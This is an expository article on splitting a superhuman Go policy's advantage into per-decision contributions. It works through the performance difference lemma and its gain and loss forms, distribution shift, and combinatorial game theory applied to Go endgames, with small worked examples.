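# Decomposing a Superhuman Policy's Advantage into Measurable Local Contributions

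## The question and the terms it needs

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a superhuman policy gets better results than the best humans. Researchers usually know the size of its advantage only as a total, such as a win rate, a rating, or the head start that makes games even. Decomposing the advantage means splitting that total into parts and assigning each part to one decision, or to one type of decision such as opening moves. For example, saying that one Go player is "two stones stronger" than another gives the size of the difference but not its source. The stronger player might open better, read fights more deeply, or just avoid one serious mistake per game.

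A strong policy's total advantage is fairly easy to measure. In a typical example, *SAI* (2019), a paper on a program that plays Go on a 9×9 board, gave a weaker network a larger and larger head start against strong networks until the games came out even, which happened at 7 points. This procedure does not show where on the board or when in the game the 7-point advantage arises. Combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that break up into independent parts, can locate the advantage in some Go endgames. For most other decisions, researchers have to estimate where it arises.

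### What "superhuman" means

"Superhuman" describes results under stated conditions, and those conditions matter. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) call a Go program strongly superhuman if it wins at least 90% of its games against the strongest current human. They assume that ELF OpenGo, an older program, meets this standard because it won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, though they acknowledge that this record supports only a win rate above about 83%, at 95% confidence. They then use ELF OpenGo's assumed strength to estimate that of KataGo, the strongest public Go engine at the time, on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven.

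KataGo combines a neural network with search, which tries out possible continuations, called playouts, before each move. Its strength depends on the number of playouts, so a claim that KataGo is superhuman needs to state that number. Without search, the network rates about 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 playouts per move, KataGo would be among the top 500 players in the world. It becomes superhuman somewhere beyond 128 playouts, and at 512 it rates about 4500, more than 600 points above the top human.

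It also doesn't mean that KataGo plays perfectly, or better than a human at every decision. Wang and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The adversary wins by steering KataGo into a blunder that loses a large ring-shaped group of stones, and human experts have learned to do the same. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals, so any measure of how much stronger KataGo is depends on the opponents chosen. These results also weaken the ratings above, which assume that players can be ranked on a single scale of strength.

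### Go in brief

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid, with Black moving first. Stones don't move once placed, but a player captures an opposing stone, or a connected chain of them, by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points cannot be captured, since the opponent cannot fill both at once. The empty points that a player's stones surround are that player's territory. The game ends when both players pass, and under Japanese and Korean rules each player counts territory plus captured stones. Chinese rules count differently, but the results rarely differ by more than a point. A ko is a position in which the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid the immediate recapture.

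Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points called komi, which are 6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents ties. Players of unequal strength use a handicap. In the convention that *SAI* describes, a handicap of one lowers White's komi to 0.5, and a handicap of two starts the game with two black stones on the board and White to move. The point value of a handicap is an estimate. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap in a 2026 match. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) gives the value of those stones as about 17 points, and 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) gives it as 18.5.

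A game has three loose phases. In the opening, players claim corners and sides, where the edges of the board help enclose territory. The middlegame consists of invasions and fights and usually lasts more than 100 moves. By the endgame, the board has divided into local areas that hardly affect one another except through ko fights, and strong players can assign each move a definite point value.

### One position, two decisions

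In an invented position near the end of a game, it is Black's turn and everything is settled except in four places. These contain four, three, two, and one white stones, and a single move settles each place. If Black plays there first, Black captures the stones and gains two points for each (one for the prisoner and one for the empty point it leaves behind). If White plays there first, the stones escape and nobody scores.

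The state is everything that bears on the rest of the game: the stones on the board, whose turn it is, and any ko ban. For each state, a policy gives the action to take or the probability of each action. Suppose White's policy is always to rescue the largest group still in danger. A strong Black always captures the largest group. A weaker Black knows only to consider the two largest remaining groups, and chooses between them by coin toss each time. Four outcomes are possible, and the weaker Black reaches each a quarter of the time.

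| Black's first capture | Black's second capture | Points for Black |
|---|---|---|
| four stones | two stones | 12 |
| four stones | one stone | 10 |
| three stones | two stones | 10 |
| three stones | one stone | 8 |

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) defines the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as the expected sum of rewards from $s$ to the end when $\pi$ makes every decision. This is commonly written $V^{\pi}(s)$. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected sum when the player takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Here the rewards are points, and the starting position has value 12 under the strong policy and 10 under coin-tossing.

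The coin-tosser is the baseline policy, the policy against which one measures a contribution. In other work the baseline might be an average professional or an earlier version of the same program. The overall gap is the difference in expected result between the strong policy and the baseline, here 2 points. A decomposition has to account for this total.

That leaves the advantage of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

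*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains advantage as the benefit of picking one action and then following the policy, compared with following the policy all along. Suppose Black captures the four stones and then goes back to tossing coins. The capture brings 8 points and the coin-toss between the last two groups brings 3 on average, for a total of 11. The baseline policy averages 10, so the capture has an advantage of 11 − 10 = +1. Capturing the three stones instead gives 6 + 3 = 9, an advantage of −1. At Black's next turn, the choice is between 4 points and 2. A coin-toss brings 3 on average, so capturing the two stones for 4 points has an advantage of +1.

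The strong policy makes two choices, each worth 1 point more than the baseline's average, and together they make up the whole gap. Each of those points is a local contribution, the part of the gap that comes from one decision. A set of local contributions that sums to the gap is an additive decomposition.

### Two words with two meanings

In ordinary speech, "Black has the advantage" means that Black is ahead, which describes the value of a position. "A superhuman policy's advantage" means the overall gap. The technical advantage is narrower than either, because it applies to one action in one state, relative to a particular policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as how much better or worse an action is than the policy's typical choice in that state. A player who is losing badly can therefore still find a move with a large positive advantage.

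It follows that the advantages of a policy's own actions, measured against its own value function and weighted by how often it takes them, average to zero. The coin-tosser's first move, for example, has an advantage of +1 half the time and −1 the other half. For a perfect policy, no action has a positive advantage, because the policy's value already assumes the best choice. A strong policy's strength is therefore visible only when we score its actions against the value function of a weaker policy.

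"Baseline" also needs care because it has two meanings. A baseline policy is a player one could put at the board. Practitioners use the same word for a number, usually the value of the state, that training algorithms often subtract from the results they learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* stresses that this subtraction makes the learning signal less noisy without changing its average.

### Five tests for a decomposition

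It is easy to produce numbers that look like a breakdown of skill. The more of these tests a proposed decomposition passes, the more useful it is.

1. The parts sum to the total. Swapping in better decisions one at a time looks like an obvious way to get the parts, but it can fail even in the small position above. Suppose White leads by 10.5 points elsewhere, komi included, and only winning counts. Then Black wins with 12 points and loses with 10 or 8. The coin-tosser wins 25% of the time and the strong policy always wins, a gap of 75 percentage points. If Black gets only the first choice right and leaves the other to the coin, the win rate rises by 25 points. Getting only the second right also adds 25. That makes 50, and the missing 25 is an interaction: it appears only when both choices are right.

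2. Someone can measure each part. The example has four outcomes, so arithmetic is enough. Go as a whole has about $10^{172}$ possible states by the count that Wang and colleagues cite, and for most positions the only available values come from an evaluator, meaning an engine, solver or statistical model whose estimates stand in for the true ones. Any error in the evaluator then becomes an error in the parts.

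3. Each part is local. A number assigned to a decision should depend on that decision and as little as possible on what happens elsewhere. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) gives a precise version of this. The advantage of an action depends on the later policy only up to the point where the action stops mattering for future rewards. When the example counts in points, capturing the four stones keeps its advantage of +1 however Black plays the next turn, because that turn offers the same choice either way. A stone in the opening may matter until the last move of the game, so for such moves this kind of locality offers much less.

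4. The decomposition names its baseline. *Direct Advantage Estimation* treats the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the expected result, and points out that with more than two actions available it is unclear which alternative to compare with. Averaging over what a policy would do settles the matter, but it makes the answer depend on the policy. Against the coin-tosser, capturing the four stones is worth 1 point. Against a baseline that always captures the second-largest group it is worth 2, and against one that already captures the largest it is worth nothing.

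5. The answer survives reasonable changes of method. In points, the strong policy's two choices contribute equally, 1 and 1. In win probability, with White 10.5 ahead elsewhere, their advantages are 25 and 50 percentage points. Both pairs sum to the right total (the advantages charge the whole interaction to the later decision), and neither unit is wrong. But "both decisions contributed equally" is true only in points, and anyone who reports it has to add the unit.

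Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. For instance, a coarse split into opening, middlegame and endgame is easier to estimate than a split by move, but it is less local. It seems better to ask which tests a given method passes than to look for a method that passes them all.

### Three different questions

People who ask where a program's strength comes from may be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one can be wrong for another.

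A decision is critical if the available actions lead to different values. Foster and Rakhlin describe an extreme case, the combination lock, which is a chain of steps with two actions at each. A single wrong action ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the last step. Every step is therefore critical, but a critical step need not contribute to the gap between two policies. If both policies choose correctly at every step before the last, and only one chooses correctly at the last, the entire gap comes from the last step.

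A decomposition of the overall gap shows where two policies differ in result. The answer depends on how large the difference is in each state and how often play reaches that state. KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups is a huge error that decides most games against the adversary, but it presumably has little effect on results against opponents who never aim for such positions.

One way to decompose the advantage is to measure how much each component of the program, such as its search or some piece of its network, contributes to better decisions. In Wang and colleagues' ratings, search with 512 playouts makes KataGo about 1762 Elo points stronger than the same network without search. This is a very large contribution, but the rating does not show whether it comes from better openings, better fights or better endgames.

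## An exact sum over decisions: the performance difference lemma

In the four-group Go position, the strong player's two captures each had an advantage of 1 point, and together they accounted for the whole 2-point gap. More generally, the overall gap between any two policies that play by the same rules exactly equals the sum of the advantages of each decision, averaged over the games that one of the policies plays. This result is called the performance difference lemma.

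*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) credits the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, often use it to prove that a training method improves a policy. It is also appealing for splitting up a player's skill because the parts always add up to the total, though that doesn't guarantee that each part means what it seems to mean.

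### Changing one player into the other

Suppose the player makes $H$ decisions in a game. At decision $h$ the player sees the state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, collects a reward and moves on to $s_{h+1}$ by the rules of the game, which may involve chance. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward when policy $\pi$ makes every decision, and write $\sigma$ for the strong policy and $\beta$ for the baseline. The lemma is then

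$$J(\sigma)-J(\beta)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[A^{\beta}_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}$ is the average over games in which the strong policy makes every decision. $A^{\beta}_h$ has the subscript $h$ because the value of a state can depend on how many decisions remain. To evaluate the expression, we let the strong policy play many games and, at each decision, work out how much better its action is than the baseline's usual choice, assuming that the baseline takes over immediately afterwards. We then add up these numbers over each game and average the totals over the games.

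Foster and Rakhlin prove the lemma by changing one policy into the other, one decision at a time. Imagine a series of hybrid players. Hybrid $k$ lets the strong policy make the first $k$ decisions and the baseline make the rest, so hybrid 0 is the baseline and hybrid $H$ is the strong policy. The overall gap is the sum of the steps between neighbouring hybrids:

$$J(\sigma)-J(\beta)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[J(\text{hybrid } h)-J(\text{hybrid } h-1)\right]$$

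Every hybrid between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is a telescoping sum.

We still need the size of one step. Hybrids $h$ and $h-1$ both use the strong policy for the first $h-1$ decisions, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities and have collected the same rewards on average. Both use the baseline after decision $h$, so they differ only at decision $h$. Hybrid $h$ takes the strong policy's action there, and its expected return from then on is $Q^{\beta}_h(s_h,a_h)$. Hybrid $h-1$ takes the baseline's action, and its expected return is $V^{\beta}_h(s_h)$. The difference is the advantage $A^{\beta}_h(s_h,a_h)$, which completes the proof.

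The argument works even if both policies are bad and the decisions depend on one another, but it requires $J$ to be an expected total reward. The probability of winning meets this requirement if a win gives a single reward of 1 at the end. Elo ratings don't meet it directly, because they are a nonlinear function of the probability of winning. The lemma can therefore split a difference in win rate against a given opponent, but not the Elo difference calculated from it.

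Some objectives that are not plain sums still have an exact version of the lemma. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) contains one for tasks in which each step can rescale everything that comes after it. It multiplies each advantage by the scaling factors of all the earlier steps, then adds up the results. For example, if the result of a climb is the product of the chances of surviving each stage, the advantage of a decision at stage five is multiplied by the chance of surviving stages one to four.

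### Sorting the terms by type

Each term in the lemma belongs to one decision in one state, so anyone can sort the terms into bins before adding them up. If $c(s)$ is the type of decision that state $s$ calls for, such as an opening move or an endgame move, then the local contribution of type $k$ is

$$C_k=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\mathbf{1}\{c(s_h)=k\}\,A^{\beta}_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

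where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As long as every state has exactly one type, every term goes into exactly one bin and the contributions sum to the gap. Merging two types or splitting one only takes addition, so a coarse table by phase of the game and a fine table by move number can never contradict each other.

Each contribution also equals the average number of decisions of that type per game times their average advantage. Suppose an engine gains 3 points from a ko fight that occurs in half of its games, and 0.05 points on each of 60 endgame moves per game. The ko fights contribute 1.5 points per game and the endgame contributes 3, even though nobody watching would notice a gain of 0.05 points on a single move.

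It is safer to define types by the state than by the action. The baseline's own advantages average to zero in every state, so when we compare the baseline with itself, each type that depends only on the state correctly contributes zero. Types that depend on the action can make nonzero contributions. When we compare the coin-tosser from the Go position with itself, "captures the larger group" contributes +1 point over the two turns and "captures the smaller group" contributes −1. The total is correctly zero, but each contribution should also be zero because the two policies are identical.

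### Counting the baseline's losses instead

The hybrids can also run the other way, with the baseline making the early decisions and the strong policy taking over later. The same cancellation gives

$$J(\sigma)-J(\beta)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[V^{\sigma}_h(s_h)-Q^{\sigma}_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

Now the baseline plays the games, and each term is the loss from its action, which is the expected result if the strong policy plays from the state, minus the expected result if the strong policy takes over after the baseline's action. We call this the loss form and the earlier equation the gain form. The bracket in the loss form is the advantage $A^{\sigma}_h(s_h,a_h)$ with its sign reversed.

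The loss form has no negative terms if the strong policy is perfect, but it can have them if the policy is only superhuman. For example, when KataGo misevaluates a ring-shaped group, an ordinary human move may well be better than KataGo's.

In both forms, a disagreement between the policies adds nothing to the sum if the two actions are equally good. Viano and colleagues use this in imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's choices. They start from the loss form with the learner as the baseline, which scores actions in the learner's states using the expert's action values. A learner trained to match the expert's result, rather than copy its behaviour, doesn't have to reproduce the expert's arbitrary preferences among equally good actions. For the same reason, counting how often two players choose different moves is a poor substitute for the lemma, because the count measures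 difference in style as much as difference in strength.

The loss form is easier to measure when the baseline is human and the strong policy is an engine. It uses human games, which exist in large numbers, and values from an engine that can play on from any position. The gain form needs the average human result from positions the engine has reached, and people may never have faced similar positions.

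### A complex or a simple position

An example with two decisions shows how much the two forms can differ. The player first chooses whether to enter a complex or a simple position, then plays it. The expected results, on a scale from 0 to 1, are as follows.

| | Complex position | Simple position |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Strong player | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The weak player picks the simple position and scores 0.5, while the strong player picks the complex one and scores 0.9, an overall gap of 0.4. Each makes the right choice given their own ability.

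The gain form uses the weak player's values to evaluate each decision in the strong player's game. The weak player would score 0.3 from the complex position instead of 0.5, so the first decision, to enter it, gets −0.2. Once there, the strong player scores 0.9 where the weak player would have scored 0.3, so the second decision gets +0.6.

In the loss form, we take the decisions from the weak player's game and score them with the strong player's values. The weak player enters the simple position, from which the strong player would score 0.6 instead of 0.9, so the first decision contributes +0.3. The weak player then scores 0.5 where the strong player would have scored 0.6, so the second decision contributes +0.1.

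Both pairs sum to 0.4, but the strong player's first decision contributes a negative amount in one and three quarters of the gap in the other. Both are correct, because complications hurt a player who will handle them like the weak player and help one who will handle them like the strong player. The total is exact, but a decision's share of it, and even the sign of that share, depends on who plays the rest of the game.

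Which form to use depends on the purpose. A coach deciding what to teach the weak player should use the −0.2, because the weak player would do worse by copying only the strong player's first decision. For a strong player taking over a game that a weak player started, the relevant number is the 0.3 that the weak player's first decision has already lost.

The two forms differ on each decision by 0.5, the size of the interaction. Replacing only the weak player's first decision changes the result by −0.2, and replacing only the second changes it by +0.1. These effects sum to −0.1, which is 0.5 less than the true gap. The gain form adds the missing 0.5 to the later decision, and the loss form adds it to the earlier one. The same happens in the Go position when only winning counts: the gain form assigns the two captures 25 and 50 percentage points, and the loss form assigns them 50 and 25. When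 the result is measured in points, there is no interaction and the two forms agree.

A longer game has many possible orders for replacing one player's decisions with the other's. The gain form replaces the earliest decision first, and the loss form replaces the latest first. Convenience is the only reason to prefer these two orders. Averaging over all orders, as the Shapley value does, would give 0.05 and 0.35 in the example.

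### The shift in visited states

Both forms use one policy's games and the other policy's values. Taking both from the baseline can give the wrong sign, although it requires only one set of records. One would go through the baseline's games, work out what the strong policy would do in each state, and score those actions with the baseline's advantages. In the example, this gives −0.2 for entering the complex position and +0.1 for playing the simple one better, a total of −0.1, which wrongly ranks the strong player below the baseline.

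| Games played by | Values taken from | First decision | Second decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong player | weak player | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| weak player | strong player | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| weak player | weak player | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| strong player | strong player | +0.3 | +0.6 | 0.9 |

The weak player's games never reach the complex position, which is where the strong player gains 0.6. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, a paper on training agents to play games, write out the term that is missing. Let $d^{\pi}_h(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at decision $h$. In the notation used above, the gap equals the sum over the baseline's states plus

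$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_s\left(d^{\sigma}_h(s)-d^{\beta}_h(s)\right)\sum_a\left(\sigma(a|s)-\beta(a|s)\right)A^{\beta}_h(s,a)$$

In the example, this extra term adds the 0.6 from the complex position, which only the strong player visits, and removes the 0.1 from the simple position, which only the weak player visits. The term is therefore +0.5, and −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4.

The error can also go in the other direction, which is the case that concerns Hessel and colleagues. Training often reuses data from an older version of a policy, which amounts to maximising the sum over the old policy's states. The new policy can score higher on that sum but play worse, for example because it now more often reaches a state it hasn't been trained on.

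They also give a limit on the damage, for tasks with discounting, where each reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as it would have one step earlier. The extra term cannot lower the result by more than

$$\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state (the total variation distance), and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The bound contains $\alpha^2$ because the extra term multiplies two differences, one in the visited states and one in the actions. With $\gamma=0.99$, a horizon of roughly 100 steps, the bound is about $0.04\,\epsilon$ for $\alpha=0.001$ and about $4\,\epsilon$ for $\alpha=0.01$. If there is any state where the two policies never choose the same action, $\alpha=1$ and the bound is about $40{,}000\,\epsilon$, although the gap cannot be larger than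 $100\,\epsilon$. The bound is therefore helpful in training, where each policy is close to the last, but useless for comparing a superhuman policy with a human one.

Kakade and Langford had already identified this problem, which they called "measure mismatch". Mixing a small share of a new policy into the current one improves performance at first in proportion to the new policy's advantage, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. But the performance gap between the current policy and an optimal one depends on the states that the optimal policy visits. Their bound on that gap therefore includes the largest ratio, across states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often the current policy does. If the current policy never visits a state that the optimal policy visits, this ratio is infinite, and the current policy's records can't rule out a gap of any size.

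One of their examples is a chain of states with the goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal in a 50-state chain. Until it gets there, its records contain no evidence that moving towards the goal is better than moving away.

### An opponent who also makes choices

The proof assumes that the same action in the same state has the same consequences under both policies. In Go, the next position Black faces depends on White's reply, so White's policy must stay the same when Black's changes. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, prove the lemma for games with any number of players in which one player switches policy and the others keep theirs. The change in that player's result is again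 a sum of advantages over the states reached under the new policy. The gap and all its parts are therefore measured against those particular opponents, as with KataGo and its adversary.

The sum is harder to interpret when both players change, as in a comparison of games between two engines with games between two amateurs. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) gives an exact version for two-player zero-sum games, but each term compares a pair of choices, one by each player, with the pair they would make in equilibrium. If both players have improved by the same amount, the total may be near zero because large terms with opposite signs cancel.

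In Go, only one player moves at a time, so we can sort the terms by whose turn it is. But Black's terms don't isolate Black's improvement, because White's new policy also affects which positions Black faces.

Changes by two players can interact, just as changes to two decisions can. The complex-or-simple example can be read as a game for two partners with a shared score, in which one chooses the position and the other plays it. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) gives an upper bound on the interaction in such games. The bound is a constant times the squares of the changes in the two partners' action probabilities, weighted by how often the original pair visits each state. Halving both changes cuts the bound to a quarter, so the combined effect of small changes is close to the sum of their separate effects. In the example, both partners change their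 choices completely, and their interaction of 0.5 is larger than the gap.

### Any value function will do

Kakade and Langford prove the lemma differently, in a way that leads to a useful generalisation. As the strong policy plays a single game, we record at each step the reward plus the change in the baseline's value from the current state to the next. When we add up these entries, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the baseline's value at the start. For a given state and action, the average entry is that action's advantage relative to the baseline.

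Nothing in this argument requires the values to be correct. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, state the lemma for any function $f$ of the state that equals zero at the end of the game. For a fixed starting state $s_1$ and rewards $r_h$, it becomes

$$J(\pi)-f(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_h+f(s_{h+1})-f(s_h)\right]$$

The function $f$ need not be the value of any policy. Cheng and colleagues, who learn from several imperfect experts, set $f(s)$ to the value of whichever expert would do best from state $s$. With a fixed start, the total is the gap between the learned policy and the best expert from that start. The individual terms can differ from what they would be if that expert were the standard throughout, because the standard for each decision is the expert who would do best from that position. The golf statistic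 strokes gained has the same structure, with $f$ based on the average number of strokes needed from each spot.

We can compare two policies using the same $f$ by applying the formula to each and subtracting, which cancels $f(s_1)$. Suppose an engine rates the starting state of the complex-or-simple example at 0.6, the complex position at 0.7 and the simple position at 0.5. The strong player's decisions then score +0.1 and +0.2, and the weak player's score −0.1 and 0. Subtracting gives +0.2 for each decision, a third way to split the same 0.4. If the engine rated the complex position at 0.8 instead, the split would be +0.3 and +0.1.

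An error in the evaluator therefore moves credit from one decision to another without changing the total, so an exact total is not evidence that the individual contributions are correct. The contributions would sum to the gap even if the evaluator assigned each state a random number, as long as it gave the same state the same number every time.

In two-player games, an engine usually evaluates a position as if both sides will continue at engine strength. This evaluation can still serve as $f$, since any $f$ is allowed. But the state $s_{h+1}$ comes after the opponent's reply, so an opponent's blunder counts as a gain for the player who moved before it. The remedy is to evaluate the position once more between the move and the reply, and to keep a separate account for each side. The total is then the sum of the two accounts. If a player wins by setting problems that opponents fail to solve,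 much of that skill will be recorded as mistakes in the opponents' account.

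## Go endgames as sums of independent games

The terms in the performance difference lemma add up even when the evaluator is wrong, so a decomposition is only as accurate as the values it uses. Late in some games of Go, those values can be calculated exactly, one region of the board at a time.

### How a board becomes a sum

Towards the end of a game, many chains of stones are safe, meaning that the opponent could not capture them even with several moves in a row. When safe stones surround a contested area, moves inside it and moves outside it do not affect each other, so the area is a subgame. If the opponent also cannot build a living group inside, the area is territory and adds a fixed number of points.

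Black and White alternate moves on the whole board, but they don't have to alternate within each region. Black can play in a corner, White can reply on the far side, and Black can then play in the corner again. An analysis of the corner must therefore cover sequences in which one player moves twice in a row, which an ordinary alternating search of the corner would never examine.

The standard notation for a region is {L|R}, where L is what Black can turn it into with one move and R is what White can turn it into. Numbers are final scores, positive for Black and negative for White. For example, the largest group in the four-group position from the first section is {8|0}. In a sum of several games, a player moves in exactly one of them each turn, and the final score is the total of their scores.

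Milnor's *Sums of Positional Games* (1953) defines sums of games in which moving is always at least as good as passing. Hanner's *Mean Play of Sums of Positional Games* (1959) works out how well a player can do in a sum by studying its parts separately. John Conway's *On Numbers and Games* (1976) contains a much more general theory, for games in which a player with no legal move loses. Berlekamp and Wolfe's *Mathematical Go* (1994) adapts this theory to Go and solves endgame problems that had stumped professionals.

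Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, reports that Elwyn Berlekamp set up a plausible endgame position, beat a Japanese champion from it, then swapped colours and beat him again. If ties were impossible, one colour could win with perfect play, so the champion lost one of the two games from a position he could have won.

### Means and temperatures

The simplest unfinished region is a switch, {a|b} with a larger than b, which one move by either player settles. Its mean value $m$ and its temperature $t$ are

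$$m=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad t=\frac{a-b}{2}$$

The switch {10|0} has mean 5 and temperature 5. A move by Black raises the mean to 10, and a move by White lowers it to 0, so the temperature is the amount either player gains by moving there.

Hanner justifies the mean by imagining many copies of the same region on one board. With 100 copies of {10|0}, the players take turns and Black gets 10 points from each of 50 copies, an average of 5 points per copy. With 101 copies, whoever starts gets one extra, but its effect on the average shrinks as the number of copies grows. Hanner proves that the average per copy converges to a single number for every region, and that this number is the same whoever moves first.

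In more complicated regions, the mean isn't always the average of the possible results, though it is in one of Hanner's examples, {{7|3}|{0|−2}}. This game takes two moves to settle. The first move has temperature 3, and the second has temperature 2 if Black made the first and 1 if White did. With many copies, the players make the first move in every copy before making the second moves. Each of the four results occurs in about a quarter of the copies, so the mean is (7 + 3 + 0 − 2)/4 = 2.

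If the 7 is changed to 13, Black's first move leaves {13|3}, which has temperature 5 and is more urgent than starting on a fresh copy. White has to answer at once, and the result is 3. Nearly every copy ends this way, so the mean is 3, although the four possible results average 3.5. If Black threatened to get 1,000 points instead of 13, the mean would still be 3, because White would still answer. Go players call a move sente if the opponent has to answer it and gote if not.

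### Cooling and the thermograph

Hanner found a way to calculate the mean without playing infinitely many copies of the region. Each time a player moves, they give the opponent a fixed number of points $t$, called a tax. The tax stands for what the player gives up by not moving elsewhere. When the tax is high enough, neither player gains by moving. The lowest tax at which this happens is the region's temperature, and the region's value at that tax is its mean.

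Later writers call this operation cooling. If $G$ is a region, $G^L$ any position that Black can move to and $G^R$ any position that White can move to, then $G$ cooled by $t$ is

$$G_t=\{\,G^L_t-t\;\mid\;G^R_t+t\,\}$$

as long as $t$ is below the temperature. Above it, $G_t$ is simply the mean. For example, {10|0} cooled by 2 is {8|2}, and at a tax of 5 both sides of the bar equal 5.

A thermograph is a graph of what a region is worth at each tax rate. It has a left wall, for the result when Black moves first, and a right wall, for the result when White does. Berlekamp (1996), in *The Economist's View of Combinatorial Games*, gives the rule for building one from the thermographs of the positions that follow:

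$$\text{left wall}_t(G)=\max_{G^L}\,\text{right wall}_t(G^L)-t$$

$$\text{right wall}_t(G)=\min_{G^R}\,\text{left wall}_t(G^R)+t$$

The walls switch sides because it is White's turn after Black moves. The two lines become a vertical mast where they meet. The height of the mast's base is the temperature, and the mast's horizontal position is the mean.

In Hanner's second example, {{13|3}|{0|−2}}, the right wall of {13|3} is 3 + t. Subtracting the tax t for Black's first move leaves 3, so the left wall of the whole region is vertical. Sente appears in a thermograph as a vertical wall like this one, because White's answer cancels the tax on Black's move. If White moves first instead, the result is {0|−2}, so the region's right wall is 0 up to a tax of 1 and t − 1 after that. The walls meet when t − 1 = 3, so the temperature is 4 and the mean is 3.

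Berlekamp also describes the mean as a fair price for the right to play Black, and the temperature as a fair price for the next move. He had two players, Yonghoan Kim and David Wolfe, bid real money on the sum of a Go region and a board of Domineering, a game of placing dominoes. Wolfe paid \$1.50 to make the first move, about three cents more than the correct price of 1 15/32 dollars. Under these rules, every bad bid and every bad move has an exact cost in cash, because the tax takes the place of the rest of the board.

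### What adds and what does not

Means add exactly. If one region has mean 5 and another has mean 3, the two together have mean 8, whatever their internal structure.

Temperatures don't add when games are summed. Hanner proves that the temperature of a sum is at most the largest temperature among its parts, and it can be much lower. The switch {1|−1} has temperature 1, but if two of them are on the board, the first player takes one and the opponent takes the other. The total is 0 whoever starts, so neither player gains by moving first. Thermographs don't add either. Berlekamp lists several games with the same thermograph as {1|−1} and shows that their sums with {1|−1} have different thermographs.

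For actual play, the most useful of Hanner's theorems concerns the final score. Let $M$ be the sum of the means, $T$ the largest temperature on the board and $V$ the score with best play when Black moves first. Then

$$M\le V\le M+T$$

If White moves first, the score is between $M-T$ and $M$. So a player who knows only the means and the largest temperature can predict the result of perfect play to within $T$ points without searching the whole board.

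The proof gives each player a strategy. The player first moves in a region with the highest temperature, then answers each of the opponent's moves in the region where it was played, as long as that region is still hotter than the board was at the start. When the opponent's move leaves no region that hot, the player measures the temperature again and starts over from the lower temperature. Berlekamp calls his version Sentestrat because the player keeps checking whether the opponent's last move was sente.

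If both players use Hanner's strategy, the final score is $M$ plus the temperature at each Black move, minus the temperature at each White move. In the four-group position, the means are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so $M$ is 10, and each group's temperature equals its mean. The formula gives 10 + 4 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 12, which is what the strong Black scored.

Always playing in the hottest region is simpler, and it is best when every region is a switch, but it can lose points otherwise. Suppose two regions are left, {14|{4|−4}} with temperature 7 and {6|−6} with temperature 6, with Black to move. If Black plays in the hotter region for 14, White takes the other for −6 and the total is 8. If Black takes the cooler region for 6, White moves in the hotter one, Black answers for 4, and the total is 10. White's move in the hotter region does less damage than its temperature suggests, because Black has a good reply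 and White has no other region left to play in. Hanner gives an example in which playing in the hottest region earns only 8 points although the means sum to 9, so this strategy doesn't even guarantee the lower bound.

### The price of a mistake

Suppose three switches are left on the board, {10|0}, {6|0} and {4|−2}, and Black is to move. Their means are 5, 3 and 1, which sum to 9. Their temperatures are 5, 3 and 3.

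Black should play in the hottest region first and take 10. White then plays in one of the other two regions, and Black plays in the last. If White reduces {6|0} to 0, Black gets 4 from {4|−2}, and if White reduces {4|−2} to −2, Black gets 6 from {6|0}. The total is 14 either way, which is the upper limit of Hanner's range, 9 + 5.

If Black starts with {4|−2} instead, the score there is 4. White then reduces {10|0} to 0, Black takes 6, and the total is 10. The mistake loses 4 points.

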